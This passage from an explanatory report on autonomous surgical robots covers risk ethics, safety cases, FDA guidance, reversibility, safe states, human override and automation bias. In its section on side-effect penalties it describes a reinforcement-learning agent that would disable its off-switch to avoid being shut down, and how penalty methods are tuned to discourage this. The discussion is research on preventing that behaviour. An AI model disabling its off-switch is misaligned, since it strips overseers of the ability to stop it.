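The fourth premise, that less total harm is always better, is a moral claim. Supporters point out that the people who die while a regulator waits are as real as the people a robot kills, even though nobody can name them. Critics reply that adding up lives ignores who gains and who loses. In the city example, pedestrians could fairly ask why ten more of them should die each year so that people in cars can be safer. But if they vetoed the change, 20 more people would die each year in total. The city would do better to look for ways to protect pedestrians, such as lower speeds, even if that meant giving up some of the gain.

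How much risk is acceptable depends partly on whether the people exposed to it have consented and could benefit. A kidney patient who chooses robotic surgery after hearing the risks has accepted them in the hope of a cure. Someone who lives next to a military target has not agreed to the risk from an autonomous weapon and does not stand to gain from it. So even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, its users need a different justification, and the law of war sets separate conditions for the attack.

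Consent can be a weak basis for accepting risk. A surgeon can't tell a patient a surgical robot's failure rate if nobody knows it, and an unconscious patient can't agree to anything. Requiring consent from everyone an activity might endanger would also rule out activities such as driving, because drivers can't get permission from every pedestrian they might hit.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to justify some risks without individual consent. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for instance, accept some danger from cars and in return get ambulances, deliveries and the right to drive. But it is hard to decide what counts as the system. If it is defined broadly enough, almost everybody benefits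 from almost everything, and a manufacturer could cite the benefits of ambulances to justify a dangerous robotaxi. Hansson's fairness requirement limits this argument, but people can still disagree about how the gains should be shared.

Contractualists hold that an action is right only if the person acting could justify it to each individual it affects, without adding up small benefits to outweigh one person's serious loss. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick applies this to a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children would die. If we compare complaints after the event, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so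 we should choose the first vaccine. Frick thinks we should compare each child's prospects beforehand, which are better with the second vaccine.

On this view, a hospital could justify the robot to every patient whose prospects it improves, even though some of them will die. But the same reasoning seems to permit a lottery that forces a few people to undergo lethal medical experiments, if the experiments would lead to enough cures to improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person when someone carries it out. By the time the experimenters begin, they know who will die and can't justify the experiment to that person.

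Suppose the manufacturer of a surgical robot discovers that the robot nearly always fails on patients with a certain unusual duct. Before the discovery, the hospital could justify using the robot on those patients by the same odds as for everyone else. Under Frick's condition, the hospital can no longer do so once a scan can identify them, however good the robot's average results remain.

### Safety cases

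Companies in several industries bring this kind of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format, which consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For a kidney robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for removing small tumours in open surgery while a surgeon supervises. The table gives some of the supporting claims.

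| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves cancer behind no more often than surgeons do | A trial in patients, with laboratory tests on every tumour | The trial excluded difficult tumours |
| The cutting tool stays inside the planned zone | Tests of the runtime monitor | The robot's map shows the tumour in the wrong place |
| The surgeon will reject a bad cutting plan | Trials with deliberately faulty plans | The surgeon can't see the hidden part of the tumour either |
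| The hospital will notice if results get worse | Laboratory reports after each operation | One hospital does too few operations to see the change |

A safety case can only deal with hazards that someone has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby report that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have come from flaws in the safety requirements or the hazard analysis behind them, and never from a failure to check the software against those requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. Boeing's analysis had not dealt properly with that kind of fault.

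People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They missed the hazard that caused the fire and left about 40% of the hazards they did list unresolved. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 radiation machine accidents, has proposed that engineers instead try to show that a system is unsafe. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

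Learned components add to these difficulties. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that developers discover much of what a modern AI model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the company using it. The safety case would then describe an earlier version of the system. They also warn that "no worse than the baseline" is a weak argument if nobody certified the baseline. The 5.5% rate for kidney surgery has this problem because it measures surgeons' results, not what a regulator has judged acceptable.

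### The FDA and surgical robots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't normally set a maximum failure rate for a medical device. For new kinds of devices and those with the highest risks, it weighs probable benefits against probable risks. For most others, including most surgical robots so far, the manufacturer has to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

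In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft of its guidance on surgical robots. According to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, it sets out the evidence that manufacturers should submit on:

- the stability of the system and its latency, which is the delay before it responds to a command
- the control of the instruments' movement and position
- the surgeon's view of the operation
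- software, wireless connections and cybersecurity
- sterilisation
- clinical results
- labelling and the training of users

Most of this evidence concerns how faithfully a robot carries out a surgeon's commands, which is what matters for the robots now in hospitals. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), from the American insurer Medmarc, reports that the draft applies to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. The draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to them. A robot with low latency and accurate position control can still cut into a tumour because its map is wrong, so a manufacturer of autonomous robots would need further evidence about the robots' decisions.

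The FDA plans to issue guidance on surgical robots, among other subjects, in the 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements in the draft and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Simulation will matter even more for autonomous robots, since Kilmer's team trained its tumour-mapping model entirely in simulation.

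The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft leaves out. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invites manufacturers, doctors, patients and the public to describe their experience with such robots and help the agency work out how to evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical questions and future policy among the topics. The agency was therefore still gathering views on autonomous robots after it had specified in some detail the evidence it wants for the robots that the draft covers.

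A separate FDA discussion paper from August 2026 suggests how the agency's thinking might develop. It concerns medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering rating these devices' risk by how autonomous they are and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. It is also considering assessing them in a similar way to how hospitals assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (FDA press release, 2026).

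The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, written by lawyers who deal with the agency, notes that existing guidance already allows a version of this trade-off, but that in their experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept it.

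The harm from this trade can be estimated for a kidney robot. Suppose the robot leaves cancer behind in 8% of operations, compared with 5.5% for surgeons, but nobody knows this when it goes on sale. Even if every hospital reported every result, the manufacturer would need about 580 operations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. By then, about 46 patients would have had cancer left behind, roughly 15 more than if surgeons had operated. Because patients would bear this risk, a hospital would need to tell each of them before surgery that the robot's failure rate was unknown.

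## Reversibility and safe states

Even when nobody knows how often a surgical robot fails, its designers can plan the procedure so that people have a chance to catch a mistake before its effects become permanent. Reversibility is how fully, easily and quickly people can undo the effects of an action. If a robot clips the main bile duct by mistake, a surgeon who notices within a minute can usually remove the clip with little harm, but if nobody notices for a week, the patient may have jaundice and need another operation.

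### What people can undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes. The classes are meant for software but also suit surgery.

| Class | In software | In gallbladder surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Taking a camera image |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Moving the closed scissors towards the duct |
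| Compensable, at a cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Clipping the wrong tube |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Cutting the main bile duct |

The boundary between the last two classes depends on how much effort and harm a reversal involves. Surgeons can rebuild a severed bile duct, but the repair is a major operation and the patient may have complications for life, so most people would call the cut irreversible. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, sets the boundary by contract, according to whether the agent can reverse an effect by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. A surgical team could set its own limits, such as two minutes and no lasting injury. It would also have to specify who must be able to reverse the action, because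 a clip that only a surgeon can remove is hard to reverse when the surgeon has left the room.

Better planning can't make an agent's past actions easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues conclude that designers can do so only by changing the agent's tools or by moving irreversible steps later in the task. In surgery, that could mean using clips that can be reopened and delaying every cut until someone has checked the clips.

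Nobody can undo a death, so reversibility in a system that can kill has to apply to the steps that lead up to one. Designers can delay a dangerous action until more information arrives, or divide it into stages. They can add checkpoints, where a person or a monitor must approve the next stage, and make sure that someone can still abort an action after it has begun. Dividing an action into stages helps only if someone checks the result of each stage, because otherwise the system just has more actions that can fail.

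Before take-off, airline pilots calculate a decision speed that serves as an explicit abort point. Up to that speed, they can still stop on the runway. Above it, they take off even if an engine has failed, and then land again. Some missiles also let an operator divert them in flight, so the attack remains reversible until shortly before impact.

### The value of waiting

Two classic economics papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), explain why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who postpone the road can still build it next year, but they can't get back a forest they have felled. Postponing therefore preserves a choice that they may later make with better information.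 The value of preserving it is called option value, or quasi-option value.

Suppose the road would be worth 20 from next year onwards, and building it now would bring an extra 3 this year. The forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability, and the planners will find out which before next year. Planners who look only at averages will build now, because the road is worth 23 and the forest is worth 15 on average. But planners who wait can build the road if the forest is worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 30. They get 20 or 30, which averages 25, compared with 23 from building now.

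Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If R is the future value of the road, F is the future value of the forest and E stands for an average over everything that might happen, then:

Option value = E[max(R, F)] − max(E[R], E[F])

In the example, the option value is 25 − 20 = 5. Option value can't be negative, because people who choose after learning the facts do at least as well on average as people who choose before. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Fisher adds that waiting has this value only if the planners learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applied the same reasoning to companies, which should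 invest only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of what they would learn.

For a single action by a robot, the comparison is simpler. Let p be the probability that the action is a serious error, d the probability that waiting would reveal the error, L the loss if the robot makes it, and c the cost of the delay. If the robot acts at once, the expected loss is pL. If it waits, the expected loss is c + p(1 − d)L. Waiting is therefore better when:

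p × d × L > c

Suppose a surgical team measures harm in extra minutes under anaesthetic and judges a severed main bile duct to be as bad as 1,000 of them. The robot has a 2% chance of having chosen the wrong duct, and an X-ray of the ducts would reveal 80% of these errors. The X-ray therefore prevents expected harm equivalent to 16 extra minutes under anaesthetic (0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000). The team should wait for the X-ray if it takes 5 minutes, but the robot should cut without it if it takes 20.

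The formula assumes that the X-ray never raises a false alarm and that correcting a detected error has no downside. It is also easy to overestimate d, which is close to zero if the robot only looks again with the same camera and learned model.

A pause becomes less valuable as the robot improves. If the robot chose the wrong duct only once in 1,000 operations, the X-ray would prevent an expected loss of 0.8 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes. If the error were fatal, the team might count it as a loss of 100,000 minutes, and the X-ray would then prevent an expected loss of 80 minutes. A team that doesn't know p can use the upper bound on it from testing. After 300 operations without a failure, that bound is 1%, so the X-ray could save up to 8 minutes on average, and a cautious team would still take it.

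### Agents that avoid irreversible effects

A team can make this calculation only for losses it has thought of. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general way to make AI agents avoid irreversible effects, including ones nobody has listed. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If a designer rewards an agent for crossing a room quickly but forgets to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path, the agent loses no reward by breaking the vase.

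Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

Total reward = r − β × D(s, b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and b is a baseline, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. D measures how much s differs from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

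A simple choice of D would be whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But once it has broken one vase, it can't get back, so it could break another hundred without further penalty. Relative reachability solves this by considering every possible state x:

D(s, b) = average over all x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to the states the agent could otherwise have reached.

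In one test, an agent on a grid has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can push it back. If the corner push put 60 of 100 possible states out of reach and the sideways push put 10 out of reach, the relative reachability penalties would be 0.6 and 0.1. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer route. Agents trained with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner, because neither route let them restore the starting position exactly.

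The choice of baseline caused other problems. When Krakovna and colleagues compared each state with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. When they compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected the reward for doing so, and then put the vase back on the belt. The agent avoided both mistakes when they compared each action with doing nothing for just that step.

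Attainable utility preservation takes a related approach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designer divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the task reward. The other goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. As few as five randomly generated goals produced cautious behaviour in these grid worlds, presumably because a box stuck in a corner makes many different goals harder to achieve.

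The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch would let the agent do more, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The simplest form of the full penalty also failed, because an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so the two choices have almost the same Q. With one auxiliary goal of staying on, and Turner and colleagues' weighting of future rewards, Q is 250 for disabling the switch and 249 for doing nothing, which makes the penalty 1 when it should be about 250. Comparing the two choices several steps ahead corrected this, and the improved agent passed all five of the team's tests. An agent with an earlier version of relative reachability failed two of them, which Turner and colleagues attribute to its baseline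 and to its ignoring gains.

Neither method is ready for an operating theatre. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states would need a trillion comparisons. In Turner's tests, an agent with too large a λ never finishes its task, because finishing ends its ability to pursue any other goal. Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent stops steering. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds little penalty. A robot that had just opened an artery would incur no penalty for letting the patient bleed, because the patient would also bleed if the robot did nothing.

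Surgery consists largely of irreversible changes that the patient wants. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish losing a diseased gallbladder from losing a healthy duct. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from people's feedback, but someone still has to specify which losses matter.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses part of the problem by adjusting λ while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But a low average rate is not enough if the remaining failures cause deaths. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested whether finished language-model agents take risky actions, rather than training them to avoid such actions.

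### Eight kidney tumours

The kidney-tumour robot that Kilmer and colleagues described in September 2026 has a check before every cut, because its designers knew that cutting was the irreversible action.

They tested the robot on hydrogel kidneys cast from the scans of four patients. One arm holds a camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum gripper. The robot first cuts a ring around the tumour, about 10 millimetres deep. It then cuts underneath in slices 3 millimetres apart and lifts the tumour a little further after each one. As it does so, the kidney changes shape and healthy tissue gradually hides the tumour from the camera. The robot therefore repeats the same steps before each cut:

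1. The camera records the shape of the visible surface.
2. A learned model estimates where the tumour, the planned margin of healthy tissue and the rest of the kidney are.
3. Conventional software plans the next cut from this map.
4. The plan appears on a screen, and the arm can't start cutting until a human supervisor approves it.
5. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot takes a new image and plans again.

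The robot completely removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts. Supervisors asked for a new plan 20 times, about one in five of the plans they saw, and eight of those requests came in a single operation. They usually asked because the software had confused the background with the kidney, so the map clearly differed from what they could see. The gripper also lost its hold on one patient's small tumour three times, and someone had to reattach the gripper by hand.

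Kilmer and colleagues also tried the robot with only one scan, taken at the start. It failed in all four attempts. In three it cut into the tumour, and in the other a supervisor stopped it because the needle had come too close to the gripper. The tissue stretches when the gripper lifts it, so the scan was soon out of date. These numbers are small, but they fit Fisher's condition that waiting is valuable when it brings new information. The team never ran the robot with fresh scans and no approval, so the results don't show how much the supervisors contributed.

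Operations took 12 minutes on average with repeated scans and six and a half with one scan, so the scans and approvals added a little over half a minute per cut. Suppose a cut into the tumour is as bad as 1,000 minutes under anaesthetic, and the check reveals 80% of bad plans. The check is then worthwhile if more than about one plan in 1,400 would cause such a cut. In a real operation, a minute's delay can do much more harm, because surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply while they cut. If each minute without blood were as bad as ten under anaesthetic, the threshold would be about one plan in 140. A surgeon who removed tumours from the same kinds of model kidney took less than four minutes and preserved more healthy tissue, but cut much closer to the tumours.

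The designers also gave the supervisor some time to abort a cut. The needle moves at no more than 2 millimetres per second and the planned margin is 6 millimetres thick, so the supervisor would have about 3 seconds to stop the needle if it turned straight towards the tumour from the edge of that margin. In practice, the thinnest part of the margin averaged 2.2 millimetres, which leaves about one second, and the supervisor may need longer than that to notice and react.

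SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, can correct some of its own errors, but Kilmer and colleagues rejected designs that depend on such corrections because a cut into a tumour often looks like any other cut. The surgeon may learn of it only when the laboratory report arrives hours or days later. By then, cancer cells may have spread, and removing more tissue may not get them all. Almost none of these errors are repaired in time, so the only way to leave cancer behind less often is to prevent bad cuts.

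### When stopping is not safe

When something goes wrong, an abort is useful only if the system can move to a safe state, a condition in which harm is unlikely. Turning off the beam is usually enough for a radiotherapy machine, and designers assume that stopping is enough for many robots.

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses stopping as the safe state for a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over surgical supplies. A separate monitor stops the robot if it detects abnormal forces, excessive joint speeds or persistent shaking. The robot then stays stopped until someone outside the system releases it, even if the readings return to normal. Stopping is sensible for this robot because a nurse can fetch supplies such as gauze instead.

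Stopping and staying put would also have been the safest response for a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car towards the side of the road to get it out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after certain crashes.

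Pulling over is often a good safe state, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But whether the robotaxi could move safely depended on what it had hit, and its perception of the crash was wrong. When a system has to choose among several safe states, the same fault that creates the need for one can therefore also make it choose the wrong one. A fixed rule to stay put doesn't depend on perceiving the crash correctly, but it would be wrong for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

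Stopping a surgical robot can leave the patient in danger even if every part of the robot stops as commanded. On Kilmer's robot, a software command halts both arms within 8 milliseconds, and an assistant can freeze them from a control panel or unplug the needle. But if the needle has just opened a blood vessel in a patient, the vessel keeps bleeding after the arms freeze, and the instruments may block the surgeon's way to it. The hydrogel kidneys used as models didn't bleed, so nothing got worse after a stop. Kilmer and colleagues say that the robot would still need a way to deal with bleeding.

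Suppose the vessel loses 200 millilitres of blood a minute. If a surgeon can move the robot's arms aside and close the vessel within a minute, most adults will come to little harm. If this takes ten minutes, the patient will have lost two litres, which can be fatal. The frozen robot is in a safe state only if a surgeon is close enough to take over in time.

When a surgical robot loses power, its jaws should stay closed if they are holding a bleeding vessel shut but open if they are gripping a healthy duct too tightly, so no single mechanical default is right for both cases. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Physical AI* that a failed physical action can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so it needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help. Designers therefore have to plan a safe state for each stage of an operation. Where no such state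 exists, they can try to shorten that stage or have a surgeon do it.

### Inaction can be irreversible too

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A tumour may spread while the patient waits for surgery, and patients may die while a hospital waits for more evidence about a robot that would have saved them. The OECD makes a similar point about public policy, where damage to a natural resource may be permanent, but a company may also be unable to recover the money it spends on equipment that it can't use for anything else.

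This is a good objection to a rule that a robot should do nothing whenever there is doubt, but it doesn't defeat the argument from option value, because any irreversible harm from waiting should be counted in c. In the X-ray example, the check prevents an expected loss of 16. If the delay has a 1% chance of causing an equally serious injury, it adds an expected loss of 10, and the team should still wait. If the chance is 2%, the added loss is 20, and the team should act. A patient with a slow-growing tumour loses very little in half a minute, so the robot can pause before each cut. If the same patient starts to bleed heavily, the pause may do more harm than any error it would reveal.

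The objection is stronger against long delays, such as keeping a useful robot out of hospitals for years. In Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anybody acts. But most of what doctors need to know about a new surgical robot comes from using it, so a hospital that waits may learn little.

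## Human override

Human override lets a person veto, stop or take over the actions of a robot that occasionally fails. It can prevent harm, but people miss some failures and also interrupt actions that were going well. A pause before an irreversible cut, for example, prevents harm only if someone uses it to catch a mistake. As the robot improves, people have fewer failures to catch and more chances to interrupt a good action.

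### Veto, stop and takeover

Each form of override makes different demands on the surgeon who supervises a gallbladder robot.

| Power | What the surgeon does | What the surgeon needs | Cost if the robot was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rejects a planned cut before it starts | A clear view of the plan and the anatomy | A short delay while the robot plans again |
| Stop | Halts the scissors on their way to the duct | Fast reactions and a safe state for the robot | An interruption, perhaps at a bad moment |
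| Takeover | Finishes the operation by hand | Practised skills and knowledge of what the robot has already done | Any harm that the surgeon does and the robot would not have done |

A surgeon who now rarely operates by hand may be good at vetoing a robot's bad plans but a poor choice to take over partway through an operation. When a manufacturer claims that a surgeon can override its robot, the hospital should therefore ask whether the manufacturer means vetoing a plan or taking over during the operation.

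### Enough time to act

An override can work only if the person finishes using it before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time a person has to intervene starts at the first sign of trouble they could see and includes any delay before the machine responds. If a surgical robot's scissors close in a fifth of a second, nobody can stop them once they start. If the robot displays the planned cut and waits for approval, the surgeon has as long as the patient's condition allows. The supervisors of the kidney robot had about three seconds at best to stop a cut that went wrong.

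Average reaction times can be misleading. A surgeon who usually reacts in a second and a half but needs more than three seconds one time in ten will miss a three-second window that often, even while watching closely. An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time for the slow reactions too, so a learned monitor's warning three seconds before a failure may come too late for a person but early enough for an automatic response.

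Operators need time to understand what a system is doing before they can take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and cockpits, noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

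### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

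| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier movements at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
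| 1 | Still holds back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has just seen the danger |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the hazard and take control, but the car did not signal when the delay began. An operator who relied on the alert would have had 0.2 seconds to react, during which the car travelled less than 4 metres.

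The operator could have met the time condition only by watching the road continuously. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

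The NTSB also found that Uber had made the crash more likely. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre re-enacted the crash with that braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy pedestrian or hit it at a much lower speed. Without it, the only remaining safeguard was one operator, watching the car on a route that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

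### When an override does more harm than good

An override also has a cost, because people sometimes interrupt a system that is working properly. Let p be the probability that an action would be a failure, h the share of failures that the person catches, and L the loss from a failure. Let f be the share of good actions that the person mistakenly overrides, and K the harm from each of these mistakes. The override reduces expected harm if:

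p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × K

Suppose a robot fails on one action in 1,000, and the surgeon supervising it prevents half of the failures but also interrupts 1% of good actions. Each mistaken interruption does a tenth as much harm as a failure. Over 100,000 actions, the surgeon prevents 50 of the 100 failures but makes 999 mistaken interruptions. Those interruptions do about as much harm as 100 failures, so patients would be safer if the surgeon could not intervene.

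With these figures, the override starts to help if the robot fails more than about once in 500 actions, or if the surgeon mistakenly interrupts fewer than one good action in 200. The hospital could also reduce the harm from each mistaken interruption by giving the surgeon a veto instead of the power to take over. Supervisors of the kidney robot asked for a new plan about one time in five. Suppose they rejected a fifth of good plans and caught only half of the bad ones, each rejection wasted half a minute, and a cut into the tumour counted as 1,000 minutes lost. Ignoring the time spent approving plans, their veto would still be worthwhile if more than one plan in 5,000 would lead to such a cut.

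### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Making the robot more reliable reduces the benefit of an override but hardly changes the harm from interrupting good actions. If the robot in the example improved to one failure in 10,000 actions, the override would do more good than harm only if the surgeon interrupted fewer than one good action in 2,000.

The surgeon's ability to catch failures would probably decline as well. If a robot fails in one operation in 1,000, a surgeon who does 150 operations a year with it would go nearly seven years between failures, on average. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. The NTSB reviewed later research and found that people are worse at detecting the failures of automated systems that seldom fail. According to Bainbridge,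 making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

With the original figures, about 95% of interventions are mistakes. A surgeon who repeatedly learns afterwards that the robot was right may sensibly become more reluctant to stop it, and will then be slower to act when it is wrong.

Taking over also requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner. But the automation usually hands over control when something unusual happens, which is when the operator needs more skill than normal. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors may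 never have that chance. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on operator training.

### Following wrong advice

Bainbridge drew mainly on studies of factories and aircraft. Newer experiments have tested whether doctors notice when an AI system is wrong. The doctors in these experiments usually use the system's advice rather than supervise a robot, but in both situations they have to decide whether to accept a machine's output.

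In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
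|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it is called automation bias. The experiment probably can't be used to estimate how large the bias is in a hospital because, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated. The radiologists also didn't read the same mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so some of the 12 may have been harder to grade regardless of the suggestions.

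In a later study from the University of Nottingham, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Their median detection rate for cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% to 39% when they used it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less. But when the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, the readers were right more often than they had been without it. If surgeons behave similarly, they may be better at rejecting an absurd cutting plan than at noticing a danger that the robot failed to mark.

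Automation bias weakens the person as an independent safeguard, because a miss by the tool makes the reader more likely to miss the cancer too. Suppose the tool misses one cancer in ten, and readers find every cancer it marks. At the Nottingham rates, readers who ignored the tool on the cancers it missed would miss 2.9% of all cancers, while readers influenced by it would miss 6.1%.

The size of the effect varies widely between studies. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, although the AI's overall effect was positive. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025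 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. Specialists who are confident in a narrow task may therefore be better at resisting bad advice.

Explaining the AI's output may not help, although it is a popular remedy. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of AI in healthcare, describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly protect them.

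### Losing skills

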